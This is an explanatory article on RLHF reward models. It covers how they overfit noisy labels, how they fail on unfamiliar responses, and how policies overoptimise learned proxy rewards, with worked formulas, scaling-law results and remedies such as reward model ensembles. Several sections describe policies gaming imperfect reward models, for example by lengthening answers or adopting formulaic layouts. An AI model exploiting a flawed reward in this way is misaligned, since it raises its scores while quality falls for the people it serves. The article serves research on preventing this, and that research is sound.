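# Reward model overfitting in RLHF, and whether offline preference methods avoid it

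## How preference training works and what it can overfit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, a separate network learns from those comparisons to score any response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct example to imitate (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

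Since 2023 many developers have instead used direct preference methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate scoring network. A scoring network is a learned approximation of human judgement and can be wrong, so some people expect that removing it also removes a source of overfitting. This is hard to assess because people use "overfitting" for several different failures, and because switching from standard RLHF to DPO usually changes more than the scoring network.

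### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the pipeline that much later work follows. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which merely continued text, into the instruction-following model InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

The work began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The resulting model usually becomes the reference model, the fixed starting point for preference training.

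Next, the fine-tuned model generated between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine responses give 36. This preference dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

The researchers then trained an explicit reward model on the comparisons. They took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer, which outputs words, and had the network output a single number for each prompt and response. Their reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the language model had 175 billion, because training at the larger size could be unstable.

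In the last stage, reinforcement learning trained the language model, now called the policy. The policy wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy in small steps towards higher scores. These prompts had no human labels, so the reward model's score was the policy's only measure of quality during this stage. The contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

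### From comparisons to scores

A comparison tells the researcher which response won. Turning it into a score requires an assumption about how scores produce choices, and nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂),

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

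The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If annotators prefer response A to response B with probability 0.8, the odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, log 4 ≈ 1.39. Rewards of 1.39 and 0 fit this preference, and so do 101.39 and 100, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards.

To train the reward model, researchers minimise the logistic loss. Writing y_w for the response that the annotator preferred and y_l for the other, the loss on one comparison is

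−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the gap is log 4, or about 1.39, in favour of A, the loss is −log 0.8, about 0.22, when an annotator chose A, and −log 0.2, about 1.61, when an annotator chose B. If many annotators judge this pair and split 80 to 20 in favour of A, this gap gives the lowest average loss. A wider gap would increase the total loss on the choices of B by more than it reduced the total loss on the choices of A.

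When each pair has a single label, as is common in preference datasets, no opposing label limits the reward gap between the two responses. If the annotator chose A, the loss falls to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Only the pair's resemblance to other pairs and the researcher's decision to stop training keep the predicted probability of A from approaching 1.

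### The KL penalty

The reinforcement learning stage does not maximise the score alone. It maximises

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy π writes, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy moves towards responses that the reference model would rarely write.

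Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The smaller β is, the less the penalty protects against errors in the reward model. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by log 4 (about 1.39), the best policy favours the higher-scoring response 4 to 1 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it favours that response by 4 to the tenth power, or more than a million to one. If the gap is a reward model error, it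 shifts the policy moderately at β = 1 but almost entirely determines the choice between the two responses at β = 0.1.

### Three failures that share a name

**Overfitting** in the strict sense is a failure to generalise from the labelled comparisons to new ones of the same kind. Labels are partly due to chance. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a reward model that reproduces every training label has learnt many that a second contractor would have reversed. When all the comparisons were shuffled into one dataset, InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight comparisons, each of which produced a separate update. Grouping all the comparisons for a prompt into one update stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on validation data.

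This failure is visible when the loss on the training pairs keeps falling while the loss on held-out pairs begins to rise. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) saw held-out loss start to rise after one to two passes through Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset (HH-RLHF), with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. They had replaced the human labels with labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model using a larger reward model's scores, so annotators' quirks could not have caused the rise.

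Estimates of the noise in public preference datasets vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool to find suspect labels, and it flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 39% of HH-RLHF. A flag is weak evidence of a mistake, since annotators can disagree in good faith and the tool may misjudge a hard comparison. Random errors also do less damage than these rates might imply, because they point in no consistent direction and so partly cancel. In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons on which guessing would score 0.5. When half the training labels were randomized, it scored 0.757.

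Quirks in preference data do not average out during training. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset, with each comparison included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They measured memorisation of a comparison as the average probability that models trained on it gave to the annotator's choice, minus the average for models not trained on it. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors of memorisation was which language model had written each response. In a second dataset, Community, one of the strongest was the wave in which the annotator was recruited. The reward models also relied on response length when scoring unfamiliar pairs, and memorised the cases in which an annotator had preferred the shorter answer.

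An ordinary held-out split can miss such quirks. If the same 21 language models wrote both the training and held-out responses, a reward model that has learnt to recognise their styles will do well on the test too. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend holding out whole groups of annotators, or all the responses of particular language models.

**Out-of-distribution error** is a wrong score for a response unlike those in the preference dataset. It can occur even when every label is correct. For example, a reward model trained only on short answers could have no sound basis for scoring a ten-page one. Researchers look for this error by testing the model on data that differs from its training data, such as a different preference dataset.

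*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) shows why a drop in accuracy on such a test is hard to interpret. HelpSteer3 has much longer prompts and preferred responses than Anthropic's helpfulness data. Of two harmlessness datasets, one ranks responses by safety and the other by several principles of responsible AI. Moving between datasets therefore changes the prompts, the style of the responses and the labelling rule at the same time. Some of the apparent errors may occur because the new annotators applied different criteria.

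In RLHF, training itself also causes the shift. The reward model is trained on responses from the fine-tuned model, but then scores a policy that moves further from that model with every update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested retraining the reward model at intervals during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to the comparisons that best represent the current policy. The policies improved on summarisation and chatbot tasks, which is evidence that the shift had been harming their performance.

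**Overoptimisation** is a failure of the policy in which further training raises the proxy reward, the learned score that the policy is trained to maximise, while true quality falls. Suppose a reward model misjudges one response in a thousand and rates a bad answer above every good one. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons would hardly change. But a policy that writes many thousands of responses during training is likely to produce the misjudged answer, and each update then makes that answer more probable. More generally, Liu and colleagues note in their survey that good average accuracy on existing comparisons doesn't guarantee accuracy on the responses that optimisation leads to.

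To detect overoptimisation, researchers need a measure of quality that was not used in training, such as fresh human judgements or a gold reward, which is usually a larger reward model that stands in for true human preference. They measure quality at several points in training, or at several values of β, and plot it against the KL divergence from the reference model. Experiments have repeatedly found the pattern that indicates overoptimisation, in which quality rises and then falls as the divergence grows.

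The failures are distinct, but one can cause another. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which one noisy label, in a region with almost no coverage, leads to overoptimisation. There are three possible responses, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second a thousand times, and with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the better response with probability σ(1), about 0.73, so there is a 27% chance that the third response wins its only comparison. If it does, the loss is lowest when the third response scores infinitely higher than the first. A policy that maximises this score with no KL penalty always gives the third response and earns a true reward of zero.

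The same example explains why stopping early helps. After one training step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first response will have about 460 more wins than losses, and the third at most one more.

Overoptimisation has causes other than label noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives two prevailing explanations from the literature. Either the reward model gives high scores to poor responses outside its training data, or it has learnt a spurious correlation and favours the wrong feature.

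### Two choices that are easy to confuse

PPO-based RLHF and DPO differ in whether they use an explicit reward model and in where the training responses come from. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, whereas online training uses responses that the current policy generates during training. Developers can make these two choices independently, and all four combinations exist.

| | Offline | Online |
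|---|---|---|
| **Explicit reward model** | DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model | PPO; online DPO with a reward model as judge |
| **No explicit reward model** | DPO | Online DPO with a prompted language model as judge |

In PPO the policy keeps writing new responses, and an explicit reward model scores them.

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It is derived by rewriting the KL-penalised objective so that the policy's own probabilities replace the reward.

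When DPO trains on pairs labelled by a reward model, it uses that model only to prepare the data. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons. They sampled 64 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned model, kept eight with a preference for high scores, and used the reward model to label pairs of them. They then trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these pairs.

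Online DPO applies the DPO loss to new pairs of responses from the current policy, and its row in the table depends on how the preferred response is chosen. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, sampled two responses at each step and prompted a large language model to choose between them, so they trained no reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which a reward model scores several responses from the policy, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the preferred and rejected responses.

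The line between the table's columns is not sharp. Guo and colleagues class the method with 64 candidates as online because a reward model gives feedback on newly generated text, but the method's inventors call it offline. It belongs in the offline column if the criterion is whether the responses are fixed before the policy trains on them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the difference as a matter of degree. In its experiments, the model that generates the responses is updated once every s training steps. Training is fully online at s = 1 and closer to offline at larger values.

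Online training does not remove distribution shift for the reward model. Guo and colleagues note that the reward model still learns from a fixed preference dataset, so the current policy's responses can differ from those it was trained to judge.

### What could disappear with the reward model

PPO and DPO differ on both dimensions of the table, the scoring network and the source of the responses. If a study finds a difference between their results, that comparison alone is not enough to attribute it to either factor.

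There is little reason to expect DPO to avoid overfitting to the labels, because it fits the same comparisons, including their noise and quirks, with the same logistic loss. It trains a different network, which might change how much is memorised; Verhoeven and colleagues list that comparison as future work. It is less clear whether DPO avoids out-of-distribution error. Offline DPO never uses a reward model to score unfamiliar responses during training, but the finished policy must still answer new prompts and give some probability to responses that no annotator compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model and a direct preference objective may both have to extrapolate once the policy reaches styles or formats that were rare in the data.

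The question is which of these failures, if any, disappears when a developer drops the explicit reward model and changes nothing else. Overoptimisation looks the most likely to disappear, since it is usually described as a policy exploiting a separate, imperfect scorer, and DPO has none. But DPO's policy still assigns an implicit reward through its own probabilities, β log(π/π_ref), and that reward comes from the same limited comparisons.

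## Testing a reward model on annotators it has not seen

If a reward model has learnt the tastes of particular annotators rather than preferences that other people share, it should be less accurate at predicting the choices of annotators it was not trained on. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with InstructGPT's contractors and found a small drop in accuracy.

### The InstructGPT test

They divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four groups, and checked how often it gave the higher score to the response that the fifth group preferred. They left out each group in turn and repeated the training with three random seeds.

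The reward models predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of the choices of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) of the choices of labellers in the group left out. The gap of 2.8 points exceeds the margins of error, so the models had learnt something specific to their own labellers. But about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing, which would score 50%, carried over to the unfamiliar labellers (19.6 points, compared with 22.4 for familiar ones).

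Both accuracies look less modest beside the labellers' rate of agreement with one another, which was 72.6%. The highest accuracy a reward model could reach is at least that rate and may be higher, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two labellers agree about 72.6% of the time, and no model can predict their choices more accurately than that. If about 84% of labellers favour the same response on each pair, two labellers still agree about 72.6% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's favourite is right about 84% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models therefore predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on about as well as another labeller's choices would have, and they may still have had room to improve.

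Later work on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset shows that disagreement does not explain every wrong prediction. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on the text alone. All stayed below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate two classes, where guessing gives 0.5. Oprea and Bâra attribute part of the difficulty to annotators who want different things, such as detailed explanations or strict refusals. But when they also gave the models each response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best result rose to 0.84.

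Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of labellers, who supplied no training data, to test the finished policies. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did, which is good evidence that the improvement was not peculiar to the original team. But this is a coarse test of whether a policy learned its labellers' quirks. GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all, so a policy could have picked up many of those quirks and still have won easily.

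### What the labellers had in common

Leaving out one group of labellers shows only how that group differs from the others, and InstructGPT's labellers had a lot in common. OpenAI selected them partly for agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75% on ranking responses and on flagging sensitive text. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Of the 19 labellers who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The labellers who judged the finished policies did not take the screening test, but they came through the same two hiring companies.

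InstructGPT's hedging shows how this test could miss an influence that all the labellers share. The model was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. If all five groups followed that instruction, a reward model that overvalued hedging would lose no accuracy on the group left out.

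For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing rather than their agreement with the researchers. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Researchers and crowdworkers later agreed on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links, and a new crowdworker who also did not check the links would make the same mistake.

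In the same sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained only on crowdworkers' labels. Fitting many people's labels at once may have averaged out some individual errors. The result is weak evidence against the literal worry, because the difference was slight and the sample had only about 320 comparisons.

A stronger test would use annotators from another country, or annotators hired and instructed by a different organisation. Verhoeven and colleagues found that an annotator's recruitment wave helps to predict memorisation, which is a reason to expect a larger gap in such a test than the 2.8 points within OpenAI's team.

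### When annotators want different things

A reward model can also pass the test while giving the higher reward to the response that is worse for its annotators on average. For example, 60% of annotators might prefer response A to response B by a reward gap of 2, while the other 40% prefer B by a gap of 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the majority choose A 88% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A wins about 53% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels therefore favours A by 0.12. Yet B is better on average by 1.2, because the minority's preference is much stronger. The reward model still passes the test if every group of annotators contains the same 60–40 mix, because it predicts a new group's choices as well as those of the groups it trained on.

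Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) raise this problem for both standard RLHF and DPO in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Both methods assume a single preference model although users differ, so it is unclear whether either satisfies users even on average. The problem is also hard to detect in the usual data. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for example, were each labelled by only one contractor to save money, so the labels don't show whether another contractor would have disagreed.

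### Repeated passes over the same labels

Reward models overfit much more visibly when they are trained on the same comparisons more than once. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model for one pass over the data. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra passes quickly worsened the validation loss. Bai and colleagues also used only one pass in every phase of reward model training, to limit overfitting.

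Even one pass through the data can train a reward model on the same response several times, as happened when the researchers shuffled InstructGPT's comparisons. They then grouped the comparisons by prompt, which kept every comparison but reduced how often each response could change the model's parameters. Each update covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. The network also processed each response only once, so a prompt with nine responses took nine computations instead of 36.

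Validation loss can rise even if the model ranks responses as accurately as before. If the model ranks a new pair wrongly with a reward gap of 1, the logistic loss is 1.31. If further training widens the gap to 5, the loss rises to 5.01, although the ranking is the same. Some of the damage from repeated passes may therefore be overconfidence. Overconfidence still matters in RLHF because policy training depends on the size of a reward gap as well as its direction. After a single pass, Bai and colleagues' reward models for helpfulness were well calibrated, meaning that the gap between two scores accurately predicted how often people would choose the higher-scoring response.

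Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to make repeated passes safer, which they call iterative data smoothing. It updates the labels as well as the model. A label starts at 1 if the annotator chose the first response and at 0 otherwise. After each pass it becomes

new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · (model's probability that the first response wins),

where s is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose the label is 1, the model predicts 0.6, and s is 0.7, the value in their language-model experiments. The new label is 0.72. On the next pass the loss on this pair is lowest at a reward gap of log(0.72/0.28), about 0.94, whereas the original label would have kept pushing the gap towards infinity.

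The method works because every label changes at the same rate, while the reward gap between two responses changes faster the more often annotators have compared them. For a frequently compared pair, the gap reaches the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. For a rarely compared pair, the label drifts towards one half before the gap has changed much, so a single unusual vote has little effect.

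In experiments where ordinary training overfitted after one or two passes, smoothing kept the held-out loss falling until it levelled off. The method still depends on when training stops. In Zhu and colleagues' simplified equations, the reward gap and the label stop changing only when the gap is zero and the label is one half, so smoothing for long enough would erase even well-supported preferences. In their experiments, they restored the model version that performed best on validation data after each epoch.

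These experiments could not test smoothing against human bias because a larger reward model supplied the labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences may contribute to overfitting alongside noise. Smoothing seems unlikely to help with a bias that all annotators share, because that bias would appear consistently across many comparisons and the method is designed to preserve consistent patterns.

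### The same labels under DPO

DPO fits the same labels with the same logistic loss as a reward model, so it cannot distinguish an annotator's quirk from a widely shared preference. In the example with the 60–40 split, a DPO policy that fits the pooled labels also gives A an advantage of 0.12 in implicit reward. When all the labels on a pair agree, DPO still pushes the gap in implicit reward towards infinity. IPO, another direct preference method, was designed to fix this weakness.

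Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, analysed how well DPO generalises when a dataset covers many values. In their motivating example, a model must say whether it would make a given statement, such as "I prefer to play it safe", and the preferred answer depends on the value in question, here risk aversion. For each of K values, the dataset has Q statements that express it and Q that oppose it, or 2KQ in all. To make the mathematics tractable, they assume one-word answers, train only the model's last layer, and stop after a limited number of steps.

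Write m for the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers to a statement. During training, the difference for statement j grows at a rate proportional to

(β²/N) · Σᵢ σ(−mᵢ) · Aᵢⱼ · Sᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of training examples and the sum runs over all of them. The factor σ(−mᵢ) shrinks as the model fits example i, so examples that it already fits have less influence. Aᵢⱼ measures the overlap between the two pairs of answers: it is 2 if the preferred and rejected answers are the same, 0 if the pairs have no answer in common, and −2 if the preferences are reversed. Sᵢⱼ measures the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two statements. Two annotators who label the same statement in opposite ways therefore pull the model in opposite directions, and a statement unlike anything in the dataset barely moves.

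Im and Li also assume that statements about each value form tight clusters, and that different values lie in unrelated directions in the model's representation. They then show that the share of new statements on which the implicit reward favours the wrong answer is at most

2KQ² e^(−Q/45).

This bound falls below 5% when Q reaches about 880 for ten values, or about 995 for a hundred. The number of examples needed per value therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, while the size of the whole dataset must grow slightly faster than in proportion to the number of values.

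These figures are a poor guide to how much data a developer needs. With ten values, the bound exceeds 100% until Q is about 730, so it gives no information about smaller datasets. The theorem also holds only with a minimum probability, and with ten values the formula for that probability is negative until Q is well above 100,000. The direction of the effect has better support. Im and Li used DPO to train all the parameters of Llama 2, an open language model, on statements about 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personality traits and beliefs. The more of these the data covered, the more slowly the difference in implicit reward grew, both on training statements and on new ones.

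K is the number of values, not annotators, and every statement in a cluster has the same preferred answer. The analysis therefore describes a favourable case, in which nobody disagrees about a given statement, and even then DPO needs more data as K grows. The guarantee covers new statements about the K values in the dataset, but not a value that the dataset omits, which is the closest equivalent to the group of labellers left out in InstructGPT.

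*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows that when users disagree, full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the best policy eventually. But no loss that trains the policy directly can both reach that policy with enough data and use the data efficiently.

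## Optimising against a reward model until quality falls

Even a reward model that predicts unfamiliar annotators' choices well can lead to overoptimisation. Measuring the resulting loss of quality takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a gold reward in place of annotators, and several later experiments copied their design.

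### The experiment

The gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. A fine-tuned language model wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Because the labels always followed the gold score, label noise cannot explain the later fall in quality.

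*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy reward model using either PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the answer, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. The gold reward model then scored the results of both methods.

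One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts vary erratically, and clear trends appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, which shows a limit of the method. Gao and colleagues note that any gap between the gold labels and what people want is a further source of overoptimisation, which their experiment could not measure.

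### Two laws and their peaks

Averaged over prompts, the gold reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's average reward to zero. The gold reward then followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

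The coefficients a and b are positive numbers fitted to each curve, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, it is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these distances into the laws gives the height of each peak.

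| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

Best-of-n therefore loses its whole gain at twice the distance where quality peaks, or four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning loses it at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

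Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is 5.9. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is 10.0, and the formula predicted the new results well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to direct preference methods.

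The same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation under PPO and best-of-n. PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n for a similar gain. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculated the highest reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and DPO stayed well below it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

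### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in gold reward. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted proxies of every size, and only the coefficient *b* fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in *b* can raise the peak substantially because *b* appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. Reducing *b* to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a divergence of 20.

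Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced its later decline, though a and b did not follow a simple formula as the dataset grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold. This contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, so the finding may be specific to this experiment.

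Gao and colleagues tested whether the small proxies only needed more training steps. They trained proxies with four passes over 2,000 comparisons and with one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000. A model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The three extra passes did not change the gold reward after optimisation, whereas the larger dataset improved it substantially. The test is weak evidence that repeated passes are harmless, because these models had barely begun to learn. InstructGPT's developers found that extra passes did harm with a much larger dataset and human labels.

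A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two policy sizes.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. With a stronger penalty, the policy only stopped moving away from the initial policy sooner, much as if training had been stopped early. The penalty can therefore keep a policy from going past the peak in gold reward, but in these runs it did not raise the peak. A developer without a gold reward also would not know where the peak lies. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

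### Why noise alone would not make quality fall

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with proxy reward s, the average gold reward is then

s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

Half of any increase in proxy reward is real if the two variances are equal, and a tenth is real if the error's variance is nine times larger. Selecting high scores favours responses whose scores are inflated by error as well as good responses, so true quality rises by less than the proxy reward. Under this formula, quality always rises in a straight line with proxy reward, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold reward rose and then fell.

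Quality falls only if the proxy's errors are related to the responses. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation takes the policy to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may learn that length is always good. As the policy keeps lengthening its answers, they will eventually become too long, and the proxy reward will keep rising while quality drops. On this reading, the proxy's random errors reduce a, while b mostly reflects its out-of-distribution errors. Larger proxies would then have a smaller b because they generalise better.

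Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound on how much a change in the responses can magnify a reward model's errors. The difference between a policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward is at most

√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution),

where the chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that distribution. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is only 0.05. If a policy confines itself to one-hundredth of the responses in the training distribution, spread evenly, the square root equals 10 and the bound is 0.5. The bound is reached if all the reward model's errors are overestimates of equal size within that hundredth. An optimiser that seeks high scores is drawn to just such a region.

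The argument that noise cannot cause a decline assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, some policies can earn unlimited proxy reward while their true quality is no better than the initial model's. A KL penalty does not rule out such policies. However, the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, so heavy-tailed error is an unlikely explanation for the usual decline.

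### Remedies that keep the reward model

If a single reward model's errors cause the decline, several reward models with different errors might prevent it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some runs, they also reversed 25% of the labels. They trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

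With best-of-n sampling, neither taking the lowest score among the reward models nor penalising their disagreement led to any overoptimisation, even with noisy labels. Taking the mean score did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, since one badly mistaken reward model can still raise the mean. With PPO, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

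Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules for combining reward models' scores from one formula, −β · log E(e^(−r/β)), where E is the average over the models' scores r. The result approaches the mean score when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

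Ensembles work less well when their members make the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy for each task. The 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best, on both summaries and assistant dialogue. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs generalised better than those from a single run, but the policies still exploited errors that every member shared. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts, and summarisers trained for quality became too wordy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging many reward models approaches the gold reward's performance if their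 errors are unbiased, but does not remove errors they share.

Larger reward models are another remedy, and NVIDIA's results suggest that they help most on unfamiliar responses. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 82,000 comparisons, and found that one pass over the data worked best. The smallest model scored only modestly lower than the largest on RewardBench (92.0 against 95.2), but the two behaved very differently in reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score mainly by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model.

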